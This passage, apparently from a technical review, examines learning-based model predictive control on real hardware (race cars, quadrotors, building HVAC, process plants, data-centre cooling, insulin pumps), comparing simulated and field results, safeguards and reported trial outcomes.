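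Huang and colleagues built the steering table from measurements of one set of tyres and then raced on another, which made the table outdated. At the 75% setting, the MAP controller hit the wall, while MPC with the GP completed ten laps. They had retrained the GP on driving data from the new tyres, so the test shows that the GP can compensate for an outdated table once it has new data, but not that the old GP would have worked without retraining.

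Some racing controllers have been tested only in simulation. *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) reports strong results for a GP-based controller on two tracks and leaves experiments on a real car to future work.

### Quadrotors in simulation and in flight

*Data-Driven MPC for Quadrotors* (Torrente, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest comparison of simulated and real results. Air resistance pushes a fast quadrotor off its path, so the team used GPs to predict the resulting acceleration from the drone's velocity. The GPs used 20 representative data points, which kept the optimisation to about 4 milliseconds. For comparison, the team also tested a correction that assumes drag is proportional to speed. The table gives the tracking errors in millimetres.

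| | Simulation, peak speed 12 m/s | Real drone, speeds up to 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, physics only | 338 | 320 |
| Circle, linear drag | 93 | 168 |
| Circle, GP | 28 | 141 or 173 |
| Figure of eight, physics only | 212 | 396 |
| Figure of eight, linear drag | 61 | 269 |
| Figure of eight, GP | 24 | 254 or 266 |

The two GP results for the real drone come from training on different flight paths. The drone flew the circle better with the GP trained on the figure of eight than with the GP trained on the circle.

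In simulation, the GP removed 93% of the error on the circle and 88% on the figure of eight. In flight, it removed 33% to 56%. On the circle, the physics-only controller had almost the same error in both settings, so testing only that controller would have made the simulator look accurate. The difference appeared after learning, probably because the GP removed the drag errors and left other errors that the simulator didn't include. This simulator assumed perfect position measurements, motors that deliver exactly the commanded thrust, and instant computation.

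The advantage of the Gaussian process (GP) over the linear correction nearly disappeared in a different simulator, which models only rotor drag, a force proportional to speed. On the compact real drone, the GP was slightly better on average. Torrente and colleagues then attached a flat board that greatly increased the drag on the body. At 8 to 10 metres per second, the drone crashed with the linear correction, while the GP reduced the error from 912 to 379 millimetres.

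Without the board and below 2 metres per second, the learned GP correction also raised the error, from 87 to 109 millimetres. This matches the earlier results for the drone with tilting rotors. Engineers who report only an average over a fast flight would miss this increase. The correction could be switched off where the physics model does better.

Later work has tested other models, such as Salzmann and colleagues' neural network, and the effect of changes to the drone. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a neural network trained in simulation and then adapted to a real quadrotor carrying an extra 350 grams, 35% of its original mass. Adaptation reduced the position error by 21% on a figure of eight and 26% on a circle. To make the real flights more robust, the researchers added a conventional method that corrects for measured disturbances.

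*ARCADE* (2025) describes a more abrupt change, in which an electromagnet releases a drone's load in mid-flight. The MPC sends commands 30 times a second, so the drone can become lighter between two commands while the model still predicts the motion of a loaded drone.

In *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026), a small Crazyflie drone flew using Gaussian processes trained only in simulation. Its tracking errors were larger in flight than in simulation, but so were those of the other controllers, including ones without a learned model. Learning alone therefore can't explain the gap. The drone still stayed within the limit the researchers had set.

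### Why real machines do worse

Even a short delay can matter in fast flight. At 14 metres per second, a drone moves 28 centimetres in the 20 milliseconds between two commands. An uncorrected delay of 10 milliseconds would leave it 14 centimetres behind its target, about as much as the error that remained on Torrente and colleagues' circle. Feedback would remove some of that lag.

Delay can also corrupt the training data. If a car responds 50 milliseconds after a steering command, pairing each command with the acceleration measured at the same moment makes the GP learn the delay as if it were a tyre effect. Huang and colleagues estimated the delay from recordings and shifted the measurements before training.

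Motors need time to change speed and can't exceed their maximum thrust. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) describes a simulated test of drone policies trained by trial and error. A policy trained with simple drone equations performed poorly once the simulator included realistic motors, probably because it switched abruptly between extreme commands that the motors couldn't follow. A policy trained with the realistic equations did best. An MPC optimiser can also choose commands that the motors can't follow if its model leaves out their delay.

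A car's maximum cornering speed grows with the square root of tyre grip. Xue and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated controller a physics model with a grip coefficient of 1.2 when the true value was 0.9. Without learning, the controller would overestimate the maximum cornering speed by about 15%. Tyres wear and warm up, and roads get wet, so a correction may not stay accurate from one day to the next. Airflow around a drone also changes near the ground or with a different load.

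**State estimation.** A simulator can give the controller the exact state, but a real machine has to estimate it. Torrente and colleagues flew their drones indoors, where an optical system measured the drones' position 100 times a second. An outdoor drone would usually have less accurate measurements.

Noise also affects learning, because the training target comes from the difference between measured and predicted velocity, divided by the time step. With velocity errors of 1 centimetre per second and a step of 20 milliseconds, the target has an error of about

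$$\frac{\sqrt2\times0.01}{0.02}\approx0.7\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because the velocities at the start and end of the step both contain errors. Longer time steps reduce this noise but average over fast effects.

### Safeguards on the real machines

Learned dynamics models can support the formal guarantees described in earlier sections. Schoellig and colleagues list no guarantee from the method itself for policies that learn by trial and error without a model, so the first PACMAN experiment relied on limits outside the policy. In tests on real machines, researchers kept some safeguards and dropped others.

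| Test | Active on the hardware | Given up or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rothstein and colleagues, tokamak MPC | Sensor checks, actuator limits | Backup command when data are missing |
| Torrente and colleagues, quadrotor | Limits on motor thrust | The GP's uncertainty estimate |
| Huang and colleagues, 1:10-scale car | Soft track limits, steering limits | The GP's uncertainty estimate |
| Xue and colleagues, race cars | Track limits, terminal set from earlier laps | Guarantee that a valid plan always exists |
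| Compton and colleagues, hopping robot | Learned margin around obstacles | Guarantee that the margin is large enough |

Xue and colleagues gave up their guarantee to save computing time. Their terminal set is built from states recorded on earlier laps that the car finished. To keep the optimisation convex, they also include the states between nearby recorded ones, and nobody has shown that the car can finish from those.

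Computing time is also a reason to simplify the uncertainty estimates. *Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation* (2026) reports tests on a simulated Crazyflie that needs a command every 20 milliseconds. The most complete calculation of how uncertainty spreads through the plan took 539 milliseconds per step. Reusing the uncertainty from the previous solution cut this to 11 milliseconds, or 6.5 with a faster solver. Tracking error stayed between 28 and 33 millimetres, compared with 230 for the physics-only controller.

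Tracking error can't show whether a simplified margin is still wide enough. The drone was allowed to fly at up to 6.5 metres per second along each axis, but the figure of eight required less than 4. The margin never had to keep the drone under its speed limit, so a margin that was much too small would have given the same tracking result.

The robot-arm trials of *Pixels to Proofs* and DiffReach, described earlier, have the same weakness. To test a safeguard, researchers have to bring the machine close to a limit or give it a bad command on purpose. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) designed the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* for that situation. It accepts commands from any controller, however unsafe, and replaces those that would take the car off the track. A safeguard backed by a proof did act on a real machine, the rotating pendulum of Nesti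 and colleagues, but not with MPC.

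## Field trials in buildings, process plants and medicine

Buildings, process plants and the human body respond to control inputs over minutes or hours, so a controller has time to compute and a person often has time to step in. Field trials have been counted most thoroughly in buildings, partly because mistakes there usually cause discomfort and waste money rather than kill people. In process plants, most published results come from companies that sell or use the controllers. Medical controllers must be tested in patients, and these trials report injuries as well as benefits.

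### How much building research leaves simulation

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found 2,892 papers on MPC and reinforcement learning (RL) for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Only 4% describe field demonstrations. They reviewed 104 such papers, which cover 52 tests in homes and 154 in commercial buildings. Another review, *Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* (2025), covers 73 real-world deployments from 2015 to 2025. Except for the newest papers, it includes only those with at least ten citations, which probably leaves out many unsuccessful trials.

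In 75% of the home tests and 71% of the commercial tests that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, the new controller only set targets, such as a room temperature, for the building's conventional controllers. In the rest, it operated valves, dampers or compressors directly. A controller that only sets targets can make a room too cold if its model is wrong, but it can't switch a compressor on and off every few seconds.

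Two-thirds of the MPC papers used simple linear models, mainly thermal circuits, which treat temperature like voltage and heat flow like electric current. These have one to three states per zone (a room or group of rooms) and a few coefficients that engineers fit to data. The field trials therefore provide much less evidence about neural networks inside MPC.

### Why reported savings are too high

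Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the papers used test methods that may give unreliable savings. In the others, weighted by the length of the test, costs fell by 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Three choices tended to inflate the figures:

- Some researchers compared the new controller with a simulation of the old one. The simulation's error is often as large as the 10–20% saving they want to measure.
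- Some controlled only part of a building. In commercial buildings, these tests showed average energy savings of 27%, against 13% for whole buildings.
- Some tested for less than a week. In homes, these tests showed average cost savings of 57%, against 22% for longer ones. A short test can use up heat stored in the walls, which the old controller then has to replace.

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, work out the error for partial control. Suppose a controller lowers one room's temperature by a degree in winter. The room loses $\alpha_{\text{out}}$ watts less to the outdoors and draws $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ watts more from its warmer neighbours. Its heater can cut both amounts, but the neighbours' heaters have to replace the second. If energy costs the same everywhere and changes slowly, the reported saving is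 too high by the fraction

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{in}}}{\alpha_{\text{out}}}.$$

In a simulated example, the controlled zone's outer walls conduct 45 watts per degree and its inner walls 90, so heat flowing in from neighboring rooms makes the reported saving about three times the true one. Over five cold days, the cost of heating the zone fell from $10.17 to $8.34, or 18%. Heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more, so the whole building saved $0.62 out of $40.66, or 1.5%. If a room has no outer walls, extra heating elsewhere offsets its entire saving. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the earlier review, 46 describe tests of only part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this heat flow.

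### Three controllers in three buildings

*Lessons Learned from Data-Driven Building Control Experiments* (Di Natale, Lian and colleagues, 2022) compares three methods tested in occupied buildings. Because the buildings and seasons differed, the comparison shows what each method needed but not which performed best.

| | Hospital in Brazil | Lecture hall in Switzerland | Apartment in Switzerland |
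|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | MPC with Gaussian processes | DeePC, which predicts from recordings | Policy trained by RL on a neural network model |
| What it set | Cooling-water valves | Electrical power of the rooftop unit | Valves of heating panels |
| Data points used | 794 | 192 | Close to 100,000 |
| Computing time per command | Typically up to 20 s | Typically under 1 s | Almost none |

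In *Experimental Data-Driven Model Predictive Control of a Hospital HVAC System*, Maddalena, Müller and colleagues (2021) controlled the HVAC in two operating rooms and a waiting room while staff used the rooms. Each room had its own learned model, a Gaussian process (GP), and the controller used these models to set the valves directly every ten minutes. The training data included random valve movements, which help to separate the valves' effect from that of the weather. The researchers started with 4,491 samples and dropped unreliable and nearly identical ones, which left between 231 and 308 per room.

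Di Natale and colleagues describe a controller that had to keep rooms below 21°C and used the variance of its Gaussian process model to tighten this limit. It calculated the variance separately at each predicted step, so the margin ignored how uncertainty builds up along the prediction horizon. They report that the controller performed well over four days, which included a chiller fault.

In the lecture hall, a first version of DeePC broke the comfort limits at about 4 and 9 in the morning, then reacted so strongly that it overheated the room at about 11. A second version planned for a range of possible disturbances, such as errors in the weather forecast, and avoided these violations on another day. The weather differed between the two days, which may explain part of the improvement. The second version ran for 20 days, with outdoor temperatures from 15 to 29°C. It also added small random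 changes to its commands to keep the new data informative.

The apartment's neural network is guaranteed to predict a higher temperature when heating increases. Di Natale and colleagues warn that an optimiser could exploit the errors of a model without this guarantee. A controller could exploit the glucose models that got insulin's effect backwards in the same way. The apartment trial also included an unplanned test of a fallback, when the connection failed for a few hours and the default controllers took over.

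### MPC and reinforcement learning in the same house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested an MPC controller and a reinforcement learning (RL) controller for a month each in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Both could only change the thermostat's target, and the heat pump's own controller operated the equipment. Both solved a predictive control problem at each step, using a thermal circuit with one state as the model. Engineers fitted the MPC model step by step and then kept it fixed, while the RL controller updated its model and cost weights every day. The trial therefore mainly compares a fixed model with one that learns during operation.

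| | MPC, fixed model | RL, daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved compared with a constant target | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4% to 30.9% | 2.6% to 38.3% |
| Estimated control work for another house | 5 days | 2 days |

The intervals overlap almost completely, and the two tests took place in different winters. The RL controller also saved energy by keeping the house colder, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. An earlier version of the paper adjusted for indoor temperature and reported efficiency gains of 12.7% for MPC and 7.3% for RL.

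The training records for the RL controller contained mostly constant thermostat targets, so they had little information about the effect of heating. Some versions of the model had lower prediction errors than the one the researchers chose, but greatly underestimated this effect. The researchers discovered this by using each model to predict the effect of one hour of full heating, a check that takes minutes.

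During the month, the model's coefficient for sunshine drifted below zero, which implies that sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues suggest this happened because the controller never tried commands just to gain information and because its plans didn't match what the equipment did. The controller converted each planned heating power into a thermostat target, but the heat pump often delivered a different power. The thermostat also used a different temperature sensor from the model.

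Lost commands can damage a learning controller in the same way. If the controller orders more heat but the message never reaches the thermostat, the records contain a large command and no warming, and the model learns to underestimate the effect of heating. The researchers recommend reading the target back from the thermostat before learning from the data. Communication and measurement failures interrupted the RL test five times, and about seven days were lost.

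### What failed in the field

In *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?*, Pritoni, Kim and colleagues describe four Californian projects between 2022 and 2025: a house, six small commercial sites, a large office and a university campus. In all four, MPC set targets for existing control systems. During six-hour periods of high prices, it cut the controlled electrical load by 30% to 80%. The prices were invented for the tests, and the results are preliminary.

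The table lists problems from these projects and from the Swiss and Brazilian tests. Most of them arose outside the thermal model, in parts of the system that simulations often leave out.

| Problem | Where | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connections, withdrawn software interfaces, server restarts | Californian sites | Watchdog programs and constant human monitoring |
| Lost connection for a few hours | Apartment | Default controllers took over |
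| Computing time rose and fell with the sunshine | Hospital | Researchers removed solar radiation from the model |
| Compressors failed in two of four rooftop units | Large office | MPC used more ventilation at night |
| Staff closed the outdoor air dampers against wildfire smoke | Large office | Researchers programmed a "smoke mode" |
| Clouds cut solar power by two megawatts in under 15 minutes | Campus | MPC had to change its plan quickly |

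Pritoni and colleagues list the response to the closed dampers as automatic, but by their own account researchers wrote the new mode. The model assumed that fresh air was available, and MPC could not detect a decision by the building's staff. A bound on the model's error, derived from normal operation, would not have covered this case either.

In this project's house, a car charger, dryer, dishwasher and air conditioner running together could overload the electrical panel. MPC planned their use 24 hours ahead, while a separate, simple rule-based controller checked the current several times a second and reduced loads before the current reached the panel's limit. The rule-based controller did not depend on the learned model or the price forecast.

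Keeping MPC running takes skilled work, which Pritoni and colleagues call the "PhD-in-the-loop" problem. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time could cost as much as a typical home saves in several years. Siemens ended its work on MPC for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019, according to *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024).

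Henze and colleagues also describe an office where MPC cut the rooftop units' energy use by about 40% over 31 days. The site's engineers then wrote simple schedules that imitate the controller, and these achieved much of the saving. Engineers can check such a schedule line by line, and it can't exploit a model's errors while it runs, but someone has to rewrite it when the building or the prices change.

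### Process plants

Companies have sold MPC with neural networks to refineries and chemical plants since the 1990s. Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell's 2003 survey of industrial MPC lists more than 4,500 installations with linear models and 93 with nonlinear ones, not all of which used neural networks. These figures, which came from the vendors, show that companies trusted neural networks in real plants early on, but they don't measure how often the networks gave wrong predictions.

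These products had to deal with unreliable gains. A gain is the amount by which an output eventually changes when an input changes by one unit. It is often hard to estimate from plant records because operators and older controllers move several inputs together. A model that understates a gain makes the controller overshoot, as in the shadow-mode example in the section on staged release. A gain with the wrong sign is worse, because feedback can correct many errors in a gain's size but not in its sign. If the true gain is 2 and the output has to rise by 6, a controller whose model has a gain of −0.5 would lower the input by 12, and the output would fall. The controller would then see a larger shortfall and lower the input again until it reached a limit.

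Pavilion Technologies trained the neural networks in its Process Perfecter product under constraints that kept each gain within a range that engineers chose. Process Perfecter used the network for the plant's steady state and a simpler dynamic model for how quickly the plant gets there. Aspen Technology's Aspen Target combined a linear model with a neural network correction. During operation it calculated how reliable the network was, and faded out the correction when the plant moved away from the training data. This left the controller with the linear model, much as a GP returns to the nominal model far from its data.

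MPC in process plants usually sends targets to conventional flow, temperature and pressure controllers, which move the valves, so the learned model rarely controls a valve directly. A separate safety system can shut the plant down.

In 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that a policy trained by reinforcement learning had operated part of a Japanese distillation plant for 35 days, including valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. The companies later reported about 40% less steam use than under manual control. The trial tested a learned policy, not a dynamics model inside an MPC optimiser.

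### Data centres

In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced neural networks that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. Google reported that they cut cooling energy by up to 40%. In 2018 it announced a version that applied settings without waiting for an operator. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible combinations of settings would affect energy use and operating conditions, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met the safety limits. Google put the average saving at about 30% after several months, up from 12% at the start.

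According to Google, the system discarded actions to which its networks assigned low confidence and worked within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. The local control system checked each command against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, and conventional rules could replace the AI. Google published no failure counts with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how often these safeguards intervened.

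*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), by Nevena Lazic and colleagues at Google, gives a more technical account of a different system. The team fitted a linear model and used MPC to control the fans and water valves that cool a server floor. The system collected data by varying its commands at random within safe ranges. After a few hours of data collection it could regulate the floor, and it was more efficient than the existing conventional controllers.

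In 2022 DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites where an RL system controlled the cooling. These figures, which are also the companies' own, are much lower than the 30% from Google's data centres, although the sites and baselines differ.

### Automated insulin delivery

In automated insulin delivery, the controller commands the pump with no conventional controller in between. The device limits doses, and patients can switch to manual control. Most systems still rely on patients to announce meals.

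The main commercial controllers do not use neural networks to predict glucose. Omnipod 5 and the Cambridge algorithm, sold as CamAPS FX, both use MPC and adapt to the patient. Omnipod 5 updates its estimate of how much insulin the patient needs each day, and CamAPS FX adjusts the parameters of its model of glucose and insulin. Both models learn only a few numbers from data, and engineers fix the direction of insulin's effect in advance.

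In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin controllers. Developers still have to test a controller on people before they can sell it.

The table shows results from trials by Tauschmann and colleagues (2018), Brown and colleagues (2019 and 2021), the Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) and Kovatchev and colleagues (2024). Time in range is the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Ketoacidosis is a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin.

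| Controller | Participants and length | Time in range | Serious events with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge algorithm | 86 people, 12 weeks | 65%, against 54% with a pump and sensor | 1 ketoacidosis |
| Control-IQ | 168 people, 6 months | 71%, against 59% with a pump and sensor | 1 ketoacidosis |
| Omnipod 5 | 235 people completed, 3 months, no control group | Rose by 15.6 points in children and 9.3 in adults | 3 cases of severe low glucose, 1 ketoacidosis |
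| iLet | 326 people, 13 weeks | 11 points higher than with usual care | Severe low glucose: 17.7 cases per 100 person-years, against 10.8 with usual care |
| Neural network imitating MPC | 15 people, 20 hours with each controller | 86%, against 87% with the original MPC | None |

The iLet figures correspond to about ten cases, compared with three in a control group half the size, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial showed better glucose control but was too small to determine the rate of rare injuries.

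The ketoacidosis cases in the Cambridge and Omnipod trials followed failures of the insulin delivery equipment. After such a failure, the controller's records include insulin that the patient never received, much as the Indiana house received heat that its thermostat hadn't called for. A better glucose model wouldn't prevent this, so the device has to detect when glucose isn't falling as it should.

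Kovatchev and colleagues trained their neural network to reproduce the doses computed by an existing MPC algorithm, as engineers did for the impact wrench. The network needed about a sixth of the algorithm's computation. Participants spent a total of 300 hours under its control with no serious events. By the 3/N rule, this rules out only rates above about one serious event per 100 hours, which is far higher than would be allowed for any device.

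Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a learned model of the patient in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They trained the model on hospital records, then used it to train a system that recommends insulin doses. In a trial with 16 hospital patients, average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, and no patient had severe low glucose. The system advised physicians and did not operate a pump. The trial had no control group, so part of the fall may reflect ordinary hospital care. Finding no severe cases among 16 patients is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 17%.
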